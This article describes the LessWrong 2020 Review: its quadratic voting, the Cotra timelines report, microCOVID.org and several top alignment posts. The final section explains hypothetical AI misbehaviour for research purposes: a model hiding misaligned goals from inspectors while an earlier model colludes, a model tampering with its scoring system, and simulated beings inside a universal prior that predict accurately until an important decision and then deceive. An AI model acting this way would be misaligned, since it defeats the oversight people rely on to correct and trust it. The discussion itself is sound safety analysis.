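# The LessWrong 2020 Review

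## How the 2020 Review worked and how it differed from the first two

LessWrong is an online forum for essays about rationality, meaning how to reason and decide well, and about other subjects that interest its users. In its annual Review, users look back at posts at least a year old and vote on which of them mattered. The third Review covered posts from 2020 and ran from December 2021 to February 2022. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, organised it and put up prize money.

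Users vote on one another's posts and comments all year round, and the points they collect are called karma. Much of the writing on the site concerns AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Researchers in that field often post on a sister site, the Alignment Forum, which automatically copies its posts to LessWrong. In *2020 Review Article*, Vaniver (2022) surveyed the better-supported nominations and was struck by the amount of alignment work, but acknowledged that people interested in alignment might simply have voted more. Other nominations included pieces on the Swiss political system and indoor lighting, and a photo of an elephant seal.

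### What the Review was for

Raymond Arnold, the LessWrong team member who announced the 2020 Review, gave it three aims. These were to improve the feedback and rewards that authors get, to produce a curated collection of the best posts, and to create common knowledge of what the community values, so that users know which posts everybody else rates highly.

The organisers thought karma did these jobs badly. *The LessWrong 2019 Review* (LessWrong team, 2020) described upvotes and comments as useful for steering attention but short-lived and often driven by news. Some posts get upvotes because everyone agrees with them and others because they suggest an exciting hypothesis, but the score doesn't show which. The team hoped that after a year the excitement would have faded but people could still remember what a post had done for them.

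The Review's vote was related to karma but did not reproduce the karma ranking. *2019 Review: Voting Results!* (Arnold and Oliver Habryka, 2021) reported little correlation between the two in either of the first two years, and Habryka treated this as a check on whether the Review was worth the effort. In the comments on the LessWrong team's *2018 Review: Voting Results!* (2020), however, a user calculated a moderate correlation of 0.355 between karma and vote totals for 2018, or 0.425 without one post that people had voted down because of its author. Some of that correlation may come from exposure, since users were more likely to have read posts that karma had moved up the page.

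The organisers also wanted written reviews, because an author can't learn from a score why a post held up. As one model, they pointed to Vanessa Kosoy's review of a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The review had won the top reviewing prize in the 2018 Review. Christiano had proposed calling an AI system aligned if it is trying to help its user, even when false beliefs about the user or the world lead it to do harm. Kosoy objected to separating an AI's motivation from its competence, and argued for dividing the problem into definition and optimisation instead. The team valued such objections to a post's basic concepts even when the reviewer had no replacement to offer.

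### The three phases

The Review opened on 2 December 2021 with a preliminary vote. Anyone who had registered before 1 January 2020 could vote in this phase and in the final vote. One positive vote was enough to nominate a post. The phase lasted until mid-December, a day longer than planned, because Arnold had forgotten that the deadline was in UTC and was behind on preparing the next phase after a weekend of solstice celebrations.

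The LessWrong team next asked users to review the 402 nominated posts by 11 January (*2020 Review: The Discussion Phase*, 2021). A post needed at least one review to reach the final vote, which was to end on 25 January. Reviewers could say how a post had changed what they did, or check whether a speculation had come true. The team also hoped reviewers would interrupt "information cascades", in which people trust a claim because other people seem to trust it. Authors could review their own posts or ask the team to remove them from the Review.

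The one-review rule affected which posts people reviewed. One user reported reviewing all of their own posts that still lacked a review, plus one by someone else that they would have been sad to lose, and skipping every post that already had a review. The rule worked well as a filter but gave people little reason to write a second review of a post. The team offered prizes for helpful reviews partly to make up for this.

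The timetable slipped in January. On the 13th, two days after discussion should have closed, Arnold was still consulting users about the design of the final ballot in *Do you want quadratic voting in the Final Voting Phase?* (2022). At least one post that reached the final vote received a review that day. The late start probably explains why voting was still open on 28 January, three days past the planned end. Arnold said the Review was then in its final week, and the team published the results on 2 February.

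### The ballot

Voters had seven buttons for each post: −9, −4, −1, 0, 1, 4 and 9. Arnold explained in *2020 Review: Final Voting* (2022) that 1 meant the post was good, 4 that it was quite important and 9 that it was extremely important. Zero meant no strong opinion. The negative buttons were for posts a voter found misleading, harmful or unimportant, with −9 the strongest. Nobody could vote on their own posts. The page showed each post's reviews alongside the buttons and put posts the user had upvoted in 2020 at the top.

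Each voter had 500 points. A vote of strength *n*, positive or negative, used *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points, which is the sum 1 + 2 + … + *n*. So a 1 used 1 point, a 4 used 10, and a 9 used 45, although a 9 counted for only nine times as much as a 1. Economists and voting theorists call this quadratic voting because the number of points used grows roughly with the square of the vote's strength.

Voters could use more than 500 points. If they did, the software scaled down the points on each of their votes in proportion so that they totaled 500, then recalculated each vote's strength from the reduced points.

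Suppose Ana gives ten posts a 9 and five posts a 4. Her votes use 450 + 50 = 500 points and count in full. Carl gives twenty posts a 9 and ten posts a 4, which comes to 1,000 points, so the software halves the points behind each vote. Each of his 9s now has 22.5 points, and solving *n*(*n* + 1)/2 = 22.5 gives a strength of about 6.2. Each of his 4s has 5 points and a strength of about 2.7. Ana's votes for her favourites are therefore stronger than Carl's votes for his. Arnold summarised the rule as giving everyone past the limit roughly the same total influence. That is exactly true of points, but less so of strength. Carl's thirty votes add up to about 152 and Ana's fifteen to 110, because spreading points over many weaker votes gives more total strength.

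The scaling dealt with a problem from the 2018 Review, in which one voter spent 10,000 points. The organisers discarded that ballot because scaling it down to 500 points in whole-number votes would have turned most of the votes into zeros. In 2020, the scaled votes could be fractions.

By 13 January, 175 users had voted, 112 of them more than once and 73 at least five times. Arnold noted that most had spent far less than the 500-point limit. The interface didn't show them a running total. Arnold thought it was fine for people to vote on just the few posts they had opinions about.

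The −1 vote was a weak spot because it used so few points. A ranking depends only on the gaps between posts, so a voter can help a favourite by marking everything else down. One user worked out that giving a −1 to nearly all of the 122 posts then on the page would use about 122 points, leaving three quarters of the budget for upvotes. If −2 had been the mildest negative vote, this would have used about 366. Arnold had already said that, if he were starting over, he would have a single negative button at −4 and an extra positive one for middling posts. But he saw few negative votes in practice and didn't think changing the system midway was worth the trouble. Another user saw no problem, arguing that blanket −1s are useful if the aim is to reward posts that many people mildly like over posts that divide them.

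### What happened to quadratic voting

The point costs came from the first Review. Ben Pace (2019) proposed them in *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review*, arguing that when every extra vote costs the same, people do best to put everything on their favourite post. Rising costs make other posts look more worthwhile, so the votes show how much a voter cares about each one. A commenter added that if *V* votes cost about *V*²/2, the next vote costs about *V*, and a sensible voter stops once another vote is worth less than that. The number of votes then measures how much the voter values the post.

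That argument assumes each vote is worth as much as the one before, but another comment pointed out why it might not be. Pace wanted the vote to select posts for a book. Once a post is certain to get in, further votes for it are wasted, so voters would hold back on the posts they liked best and rely on others to vote for them. A voting theorist worried instead that factions could coordinate their votes, and that quadratic voting would resist this no better than other methods. But the theorist also called the Review nearly the ideal case for quadratic voting, because its voters were engaged, shared values and had few factions. That seems right for a low-stakes vote among a few hundred regulars, and strategic voting looks like a smaller danger than voters not understanding the system.

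In both earlier reviews, voters first sorted posts into five buckets, from "No" to "Crucial". The software converted the buckets into quadratic votes, which voters could then adjust post by post until they had used up their 500 points. The 2020 Review kept the vote costs but removed the adjustment step. Arnold didn't think a second voting system was worth the added complexity. He also found the raw button votes more believable than the previous year's, because they looked like people's actual opinions of the posts, whereas the earlier ones had felt more like an arbitrary sorting signal. At the start of the Review, he had planned to round the 2019 votes to the nearest 1, 4 or 9 to see whether the results changed much.

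Few users argued for bringing the fine-tuning back, and those who did cared mostly about experimenting with a new voting system. One said people rarely have the energy to try one, and that anyone who wouldn't back it here was in effect against new voting systems everywhere. An opponent called quadratic voting confusing and the 1-4-9 scale simple. Arnold wasn't sure the new ballot was simpler. Voters saw the old ballot's complexity at the outset, but the new ballot's complexity was hidden, since the value of a vote depended on how many others the same person had cast.

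### Other changes since 2018 and 2019

| | 2018 Review | 2019 Review | 2020 Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could vote | Users with at least 1,000 karma | Users registered before 2019 | Users registered before 2020 |
| To be nominated | Two nominations | Two nominations | One positive preliminary vote |
| To reach the final vote | No further test | One review | One review |
| Ballot | Five buckets, then fine-tuning | Five buckets, then fine-tuning | Seven buttons |
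| Posts in the final vote | 75 | 116 | 122 |
| Voters | 59 | 88 | 211 |

From 2019 on, the organisers tallied voters with at least 1,000 karma separately and gave their votes more weight.

The preliminary vote was added mainly because the number of posts had grown. The first Review had about 1,500 posts to consider, and by 2020 the yearly number had reached 3,000. Under the old rules, a user nominated a post by writing a comment in its favour, and somebody else later wrote a review that often made the same point. Arnold merged the two kinds of comment and let users nominate posts with a click. The published preliminary results also gave reviewers a rough ranking, so they could skip posts that everyone found mediocre, and anyone who thought a post ranked too low could write a review defending it.

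Merging nominations and reviews had a downside. One person who looked over the new interface found writing a review more intimidating than writing a nomination, and Arnold wondered whether authors would miss the short notes of thanks that nominations had brought them. Three years later he was still unsure about the merger, and Arnold (2024), writing as Raemon in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, said he might separate the two again. By then a post needed two positive votes to get past the first stage, up from one in the 2020 Review.

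Arnold also changed the question put to voters. The earlier votes had officially been about what to print in a book, which counted against posts that were very long or no fun to read, even if they had contributed a lot. In 2020 he asked people to judge how important a post was as an intellectual contribution and to leave the format to the moderators. This suited 2020, when many posts gave urgent advice about COVID-19 that had since gone out of date. The LessWrong team suggested judging those posts by how well the author had reasoned under uncertainty at the time. The change also made room for a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, which the team could not have sold in a book.

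Donation buttons for high-ranking posts were also new. Arnold wanted some authors to be able to go from writing as a hobby to doing paid research. He had considered letting readers support authors year-round, as the newsletter platform Substack does, but feared that the posts that move people to donate are often tribal or political. This worried him less during the Review, when users were comparing posts from a whole year. A reader objected that a public promise to pay for the best posts of 2022 would be a better incentive than rewarding work already done. Arnold replied that paying now was one of the more credible ways to show that good posts would earn money later.

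### Turnout

*Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022) reports 400 nominated posts, two fewer than at the start of the discussion phase. Of these, 121 had at least one review. The 211 voters cast 2,877 votes, about 14 each. In the 2018 Review, 59 of the 430 eligible users voted on 75 posts, and 39 users wrote 120 reviews.

The number of voters rose from 59 in the first Review to 211 in the 2020 Review, but this overstates the growth in interest because only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the first year. In the 2019 Review, 61 of the 88 voters had 1,000 karma or more, so nearly all of the increase from 59 came from letting other users vote. The eligibility rule was much the same in 2020, so the rise from 88 to 211 is more likely due to the easier ballot, which let people vote with one click wherever a post appeared on the site. Participation stayed high in the next year's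 Review, with 238 voters and 149 reviewed posts, according to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (2023).

Each post's rank depended on a small number of voters. The 2018 organisers had estimated that moderate votes from two or three users could move a post by about ten positions, and advised readers not to agonise over whether a post came 42nd or 43rd. Posts received somewhat more votes in 2020, an average of around 24 compared with a median of 17 in 2018, but the advice still applies outside the top few places.

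The published table omitted one post, Vaniver's "Circling as Cousin to Rationality", an essay on a social practice called Circling. A user discovered the omission after remembering 122 posts on the voting page and comparing the lists. Vaniver had published the essay at 2:16 in the morning, Central European Time, on 1 January 2020, when it was still 2019 in California. The organisers suspected that different parts of the site's code used different time zones. The full results had included the post, in 105th place. This was the second time that a time-zone mix-up over a deadline had affected it.

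## The two posts that came first: an AI timelines report and a COVID risk calculator

The top post in the 2020 Review depended on whose votes were counted. Among voters with at least 1,000 karma, first place went to a draft report on when AI might transform the world, by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Among all voters, it went to the announcement of microCOVID.org, a website that estimates the risk of catching COVID-19 from everyday activities.

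### Whose votes counted

The main table in *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* counts only the votes of users with at least 1000 karma, and Cotra's report ranks first in it. The report also had a very large lead among Alignment Forum users. When everyone's votes were counted equally, microCOVID.org won by a very wide margin.

One user objected that restricting the vote to users with 1000+ karma would have been defensible, but inviting everybody to vote and then apparently ignoring most of them in the table was unfair. Raymond Arnold replied that the restriction was in the heading above the table, along with a link to the full results, which the user admitted missing. Arnold added that the choice of tally barely affected the top ten, only swapping "The ground of optimization" and "Simulacra Levels and their Interactions" between 10th and 11th place. The user agreed that little else depended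 on it, apart from first place.

The user had also suggested counting 1000+ karma votes double as a compromise, which is the same as averaging the two published scores. If *S*₁₀₀₀ is a post's score from 1000+ karma voters and *S*ₐₗₗ is its score from everyone, the other voters contributed *S*ₐₗₗ − *S*₁₀₀₀. Halving their contribution gives *S*₁₀₀₀ + (*S*ₐₗₗ − *S*₁₀₀₀)/2, or (*S*ₐₗₗ + *S*₁₀₀₀)/2. Arnold preferred triple weight, which means dividing the other voters' contribution by three. The scores below are invented to show the effect.

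| Invented scores | AI timelines report | COVID calculator |
|---|---|---|
| 1000+ karma voters | 300 | 290 |
| Other voters | 60 | 240 |
| All votes equal | 360 | 530 |
| 1000+ karma votes count double | 330 | 410 |
| 1000+ karma votes count triple | 320 | 370 |

With these numbers, the report would win only if a 1000+ karma vote counted for more than 18 ordinary ones. Similarly, in the real vote, Arnold found that microCOVID.org kept a large lead even with triple weighting. In the 1000+ karma tally, he saw four posts close together at the top, so Cotra's report had won there only narrowly. He was looking for "cliffs", sharp drops in the scores that might show which posts belonged in the site's long-term canon.

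The user thought the split was unsurprising, since users with 1000+ karma probably care more about technical AI posts than the wider readership does. Arnold responded by treating both posts as winners.

### How Cotra's report made its forecast

Cotra posted *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) in September 2020. It forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the industrial revolution. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that Open Philanthropy called the report informal, although it was 169 pages long and could influence millions of dollars in grants. Cotra asked readers not to share its charts on social media, because many of the numbers were still changing and the conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's official view.

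The report treats computation as the key constraint and estimates how much it would take to train a transformative AI system, and when somebody could afford that much. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took roughly 10²³ FLOPs to train.

Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, so Cotra used biology to make a range of guesses, called "biological anchors". The lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. From this, Cotra estimated that training would take about 10²⁸ FLOPs with 2020 algorithms. The highest anchor was all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution.

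Between these came estimates for a system that uses about as much computation as a human brain when it runs. Training such a system takes far more than running it, because it has to work through an enormous number of examples:

training FLOPs = FLOPs per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra based the first term, FLOPs per second, on estimates of the brain, and the last, the number of examples, on scaling laws, which relate a model's size to the data it needs. The middle term, the "horizon", is how long the system must act before it can learn whether it did well. Suppose a system runs at 10¹⁶ FLOPs per second and needs 10¹² examples (an invented figure). If each example lasts a second, training takes 10²⁸ FLOPs. If each lasts 10⁴ seconds, or about three hours, training takes 10³² FLOPs. Cotra was unsure which horizon was right and calculated versions with horizons from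 short to long.

She then combined the anchors into one probability distribution. She spread 90% of the weight over them and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low, according to a guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

Cotra next estimated how the requirement would fall as algorithms improved. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with about 44 times less training computation, so the amount needed had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but couldn't yet measure progress on a system that didn't exist. She also forecast how fast the price of computation would fall and how much more companies would spend on their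 largest training runs.

Together these gave a probability for each year. If a company could afford 10³⁰ FLOPs in some year, and the distribution for that year gave a 30% chance that training would require 10³⁰ FLOPs or less, the probability was 30%. This is the chance that training the system has become affordable. Building it could take longer, and Cotra did not model outside events that might halt AI research.

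The report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median was about 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had been picturing AI that could do nearly all remote work, including scientific research. Her main reason for the change was that she now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. This lower threshold also made short horizons more plausible, since an AI programmer might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does.

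### The argument over the method

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, reviewed *Draft report on AI timelines* for the 2020 Review and called it the best thing anyone had written on the subject. He compared it to a climate model, and other forecasts to extrapolating a temperature graph or polling people with vaguely relevant credentials. He thought the computation requirement should be lower than Cotra estimated and might fall faster. He also wanted to forecast the point of no return, after which people could no longer steer the outcome, rather than the arrival of transformative AI.

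Kokotajlo defended the framework because it assumes very little. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can still use it, by raising the 2020 requirement and replacing the algorithmic trend with a trend in data collection. He therefore thought people should adjust Cotra's model rather than average her date with dates from other methods. This is a good argument for using the framework to organise a disagreement. But a model that can accommodate almost any view gets its date from the numbers people put in, and Kokotajlo's review gave little reason to trust the numbers Cotra chose.

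Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, argued that the whole approach was a mistake, partly through a dialogue with fictional characters. Alexander's account of the critique begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used much the same method to predict human-level AI by 2010. Moravec's forecast of processing power was almost exactly right, and his estimate for the brain was within about a factor of 100 of Cotra's, but human-level AI did not arrive. Cotra could reply that Moravec counted the computation needed to run a mind but left out the much larger amount needed to train one. That explains his error, but Yudkowsky could answer that her own estimate might omit something just as large.

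Yudkowsky also expected a paradigm shift that no smooth trend in algorithmic efficiency would capture. Between 1900 and 1920, people learned to build aeroplanes without steadily improving the efficiency of an earlier way of flying. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky on 23 December 2021, while the Review was under way. He had also written for sceptics in general in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he agreed that the method had most of the specific weaknesses people had raised but still found it useful. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, called the method the best available way to make a best guess. He thought that, even setting the details aside, computation would probably reach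 some of the report's more extreme milestones this century, which strongly suggested that transformative AI was feasible. This is a good reply to people who think AI is centuries away, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky, who expected AI sooner than the report forecast and did not dispute a late upper bound.

### The forecast in 2026

Although 2052 is a long way off, researchers can already check the report's inputs. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) used John Crox's comparison of Cotra's and Tom Davidson's assumptions with measurements by Epoch AI. Davidson had published an updated version of the model in 2023. Both forecasters came close on spending and the price of computation, but they did not account for companies running each training job for longer. Their big error was expecting algorithmic efficiency to improve about 1.3-fold a year, when it improved about 3-fold.

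Physical computation for the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year. Combined with gains in efficiency, this meant "effective" computation grew 10.7-fold a year, while the forecasters had expected 3.6-fold. Alexander describes the distance to human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. Counting from 2020, constant growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover that distance in about 22 years, by 2042, and growth of 10.7-fold would cover it in about 12 years, by 2032. Cotra's median was later than either date, partly because she assumed limits to how far algorithms could improve. Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's more detailed model and got 2030.

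Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. AlexNet also turned out to be a poor guide, because researchers had already found most of the easy efficiency gains on such tasks, while frontier AI still had plenty of room to improve. The blogger nostalgebraist had noticed at the time that the algorithm forecast relied mainly on one paper about image classifiers, though his main complaint was that the report depended on Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later criticised the model for using fixed values for such inputs instead of ranges, which would have shown how much the answer depended on them.

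Alexander concludes that Cotra had a good model and one bad number. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disagrees, arguing that averaging several estimates helps only if the process producing them is sound, and that Cotra's evolution anchor, over 90% of which came from the nervous systems of nematode worms, should have made people doubt the process. Alexander replies that the high and low anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the date. Another disagreement is over whether Yudkowsky's new paradigm has arrived. Since about 2024, companies have improved results by having models do more computation while answering a question. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* counts this as the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind, but Alexander thinks it was too small.

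A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, pointed out another weakness, which Alexander shared in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated how far 2020 algorithms lagged behind the brain by comparing human technology with nature, for example dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later, so they were weak evidence about algorithms in 2020.

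The measurements support Alexander's diagnosis, since correcting one or two inputs brings the date close to current forecasts. But they also support the critics' view that readers should not have put much weight on the median, because the 169-page report, though carefully modelled, depended most on the input Cotra had researched least.

Cotra's recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. She also predicted that by then the best models would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered the second figure much too low and guessed over 100 hours. In November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discussed an investigation by her employer METR,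 which evaluates AI systems. The investigation found that AI capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast in the past year as in the year before, and that AI's own work was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Cotra wrote that, taken at face value, this points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

Kokotajlo, who had wanted earlier dates in his review, now expects transformative AI very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which he co-wrote, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil has a later median of 2040 for full automation,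 with about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Even Erdil's median is about a decade earlier than Cotra's was in 2020.

### How microCOVID.org worked

*microCOVID.org* (catherio, 2020), the other winner, made much more modest predictions. The post, published on 29 August 2020, announced a site that catherio had built with several friends. The site offered a web calculator, a spreadsheet for tracking risk over time, and a white paper explaining the method. It measured risk in microCOVIDs, each a one-in-a-million chance of catching COVID-19.

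The calculation multiplied person risk, the chance that the other person is infectious, by activity risk, the chance of catching the virus from them if they are. To use invented figures, suppose a friend has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being infectious, and an hour's conversation indoors with an infectious person carries a 5% chance of infection. The risk is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 50 microCOVIDs. Moving the conversation outdoors lowers the activity risk, and meeting a friend who sees fewer people lowers the person risk.

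Small risks like these add up almost exactly, so people could budget for them. *microCOVID.org* described a shared house whose members allowed themselves 3,000 microCOVIDs a year outside the home, or about 58 a week. The invented conversation would use up most of a week's allowance. Another house reportedly allowed only 4 a week. Mental Floss reported in *COVID-19 Risk Calculator Helps You Keep Your Exposure Low* that the calculator's default was 200 a week. That is about 10,000 a year, or roughly a 1% chance of infection. Simple addition doesn't work for large risks, since a million separate one-microCOVID exposures carry a risk of about 63%, not 100%.

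The budget depended on how much risk people considered acceptable, which they couldn't work out from precise numbers. F. Perry Wilson, an epidemiologist at Yale, warned that the tool could give people a false sense of security. A user on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *microCOVID.org* had nearly the opposite worry. The site's documentation described a 1,000-microCOVID event as borderline reckless, which the user thought implied a very low tolerance for everyday risks such as driving.

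### Usefulness and lasting value

Nobody seriously disputed that microCOVID.org had been useful. One reviewer called it probably the most visibly useful thing the community had done about the pandemic in 2020. The reviewer already knew the idea from the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, and thought the innovation was combining data on how likely different activities were to spread the virus with regularly updated case counts. For the reviewer, the main benefit was that housemates could agree on a risk budget and stop arguing about each outing.

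But several users asked Arnold whether the Review was meant to reward a calculator. Voters were supposed to judge intellectual contributions, and these users doubted that the calculator was one or that its announcement would make sense in a book. Arnold said that if he printed anything, it would be the white paper, which he considered enduring intellectual work. He had also found the general method valuable, especially breaking risk into units that add up and separating person risk from activity risk, and he saw the site as a good example of turning the community's ideas into a product. Another reviewer thought the community should put more of its effort into making things and less into writing.

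Arnold's case is convincing for the white paper, but people voted on a short announcement with a link. Most voters were probably rewarding the project as a whole. It would also be odd to mark down the calculator for its dated case counts but not Cotra's report for its dated numbers, since the framework has lasted better than the numbers in both.

A reviewer of an early collection of COVID safety advice praised its recommendation of masks, which was controversial at the time, but found that its advice to cover surfaces with copper tape had turned out to be mostly irrelevant. Vaniver argued in the comments on *2020 Review* that pandemic posts like this one were still worth reviewing if they had been important. Reviewers could ask what effect a post had and what the author could have written instead.

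Vaniver also expected readers to use the new donation buttons for posts that had been very useful once but weren't worth rereading. At least one donor did, reporting in the comments on *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* that they gave microCOVID.org five times as much as any other post on their list because it had been worth many times that amount to them.

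## The leading technical alignment posts and what their reviewers said

Cotra's report came first among voters with at least 1,000 karma, and Alex Flint's "The ground of optimization" came 10th or 11th, depending on the tally. Other alignment posts in the top 50 included Evan Hubinger's overview of 11 proposals for safe AI, Mark Xu's "The Solomonoff Prior is Malign", and John Wentworth's "The Pointers Problem" and "Alignment By Default". All of these are in LessWrong's online collection of winners, which holds the top 50 posts from each Review, according to *New LessWrong review winner UI*.

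Vaniver's *2020 Review Article* groups Hubinger's post with others that collected earlier work, and Flint's with attempts to define the field's concepts. Vaniver was surprised by how much continuity there was between the 2020 posts and what people were writing a year later. He took this partly as a sign that the field was maturing, with more people building steadily on narrow topics and fewer chasing fads. Hubinger relied on the argument that Xu explained, and Wentworth linked that argument to his own pointers problem when he reviewed Xu's post.

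### Eleven proposals and four criteria

Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) judged all 11 on the same four criteria, whereas most earlier writers had analysed one alignment proposal at a time. One of the 11 was imitative amplification with intermittent oversight, in which a person answers questions with help from an AI model, and developers train the model to imitate the answers that the two produce together. The improved model then helps the person answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. At intervals, the person and an earlier version of the model inspect the new one for signs of deception.

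| Criterion | Question | Applied to this proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Would a model that did its training task perfectly be safe? | Only if a person who could consult endless copies of themselves would give safe answers |
| Inner alignment | Will training produce a model that really pursues that task? | Only if the inspections catch models that merely pretend to |
| Training competitiveness | Could a team with a reasonable lead use the method and keep some of its lead? | Only if learning by imitation is about as cheap as rival methods |
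| Performance competitiveness | Would the finished system be as capable as its rivals? | Only if people consulting copies of themselves could solve the problems that matter |

Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out a weakness in the inspections. A model might realise that its goals differ from people's and decide to hide this, but the earlier model helping to inspect it might then realise the same thing and join in the deception. Hubinger agreed, and said the inspectors would have to catch a model before it became deceptive. He suggested checking that it was "myopic", meaning it cared only about its current answer and so had nothing to gain later from deceiving anyone now. He also acknowledged that the new model could become stronger than the system it had learned to imitate, so nobody could be sure that the inspectors were stronger than the model.

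In a review in the Alignment Forum's *Reviews 2020*, Kokotajlo still called the post the best overview of the field he knew. He used it to bring others up to date and often went back to it himself. He hoped it would grow into an official, regularly updated list, so that people could ask AI developers which proposal they planned to use. Hubinger didn't want to maintain such a list but liked the idea of writing a new version each year. The organisers thought Kokotajlo's review had probably helped the post rank highly.

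The most serious criticism came in an Alignment Newsletter summary. Hubinger defined outer alignment by what a perfect model would do, but for almost any training objective, the perfect strategy is arguably to tamper with the scoring system so that it always records the best score. Taken literally, the definition would then rule out every proposal, including those that would work well in practice.

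Another reader saw no difference between the two kinds of competitiveness, since developers can usually get better performance by training for longer. One answer was that most systems eventually stop improving, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Another was that developers pay for training once but suffer poor performance every time they use the system. These answers justify keeping the criteria separate.

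The list was also less varied than its length suggests, since seven of the 11 proposals combined a recursive method, in which AI helps people supervise AI, with some way of checking the resulting model. Hubinger noted that every proposal needed some ability to interpret what happens inside a model, and he thought researchers had not explored the full range of options. One commenter agreed, and worried that the field was converging on a single approach when it had originally wanted a portfolio.

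Another commenter doubted that any system trained on human feedback could compete with one like AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. The doubt was fair for chess, but human feedback later became a standard part of training commercial chatbots.

### Could a perfect predictor be dangerous?

A reader asked Hubinger why he treated the "malign universal prior" as a problem of outer alignment. He replied that perfect prediction would require something like reasoning from this prior. If such reasoning is dangerous, even a model that does exactly what its developers trained it to do is dangerous. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) builds on an argument by Paul Christiano to explain why such reasoning might be dangerous.

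The Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior, gives a probability to any string of symbols. It considers every program that prints the string and gives more weight to shorter ones:

probability of *x* ∝ sum of 2^(−length of *p* in bits), over all programs *p* that print *x*

Under the Solomonoff prior, a program 10 bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 as much weight. To predict what follows 0101, one compares the probabilities of 01010 and 01011. No computer can calculate the prior exactly, but theorists use it as an ideal model of learning from data.

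The shortest program for a task may work by running a program written in another language. Xu invented a programming language, python^10, in which programmers must type every character ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in python^10 is to put an ordinary Python program in quotation marks and add one command that runs it. If python^10 had safety features that Python lacked, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass them.

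In the case Xu worried about, the detour is another universe:

1. The prior ignores how long a program takes to run, so a program that simulates a whole universe from simple laws can be very short.
2. Intelligent beings with their own goals will evolve in some of these universes.
3. They can work out which parts of their universe a simple program would read as its output, and take control of those parts.
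4. They simulate our world and output accurate predictions until somebody uses the prior to make an important decision. Then they output whatever serves their goals.

Xu roughly estimated how short such a program could be. He thought Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation that can produce complex patterns, might take about 16 bytes, including its rules, a starting layout and a method of reading the output. He gave 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range for a universe containing intelligent life. Describing the circumstances of an important decision in our world would take at least a million bytes, so the extra universe would add little to the program's length.

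The beings could also concentrate their efforts. Different programming languages give different versions of the prior, and Xu guessed that between one in a million and one in a billion universes would use a version that favoured the beings. If only one decision in a thousand was important, they could gain a factor of 10⁹ to 10¹² by ignoring all other universes and decisions, as much as they would gain by shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

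One objection is that a program that predicts well and later turns malign must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu answered that nobody has to write the change into the program, because the beings choose it themselves. Another objection is that beings with different goals would cancel one another out. Xu replied that one especially simple universe might dominate, or that 100 equally influential universes could each act with a 1% chance.

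Wentworth thought the argument overlooked a mathematical guarantee. In any world that a computer could simulate, a predictor using the Solomonoff prior will do as well as the best program, given enough data. Beings who distort its predictions make errors, and the predictor then gives them less weight, so enough training should remove their influence, although nobody can calculate how much is enough. The guarantee fails if the world contains the predictor or responds to its predictions. For example, someone could run a copy of the predictor to learn its prediction and then make the opposite happen. Wentworth concluded that the danger came from the predictor's surroundings, and expected it to disappear once researchers understood how an AI should reason about a world that includes itself.

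A commenter replied that the beings could behave well until an important decision that nobody could give feedback on. This is a strong reply, because the guarantee limits how many errors the predictor makes but not when it makes them, and one error could be catastrophic. Wentworth agreed that feedback was closer to the core problem than his own explanation. He thought it mattered whether people could tell which decision was right, since otherwise they couldn't create suitable training data. The commenter added that people would also need to find the dangerous cases before the AI faced them for real, but conceded that the malign prior was unlikely to be very important in realistic cases.

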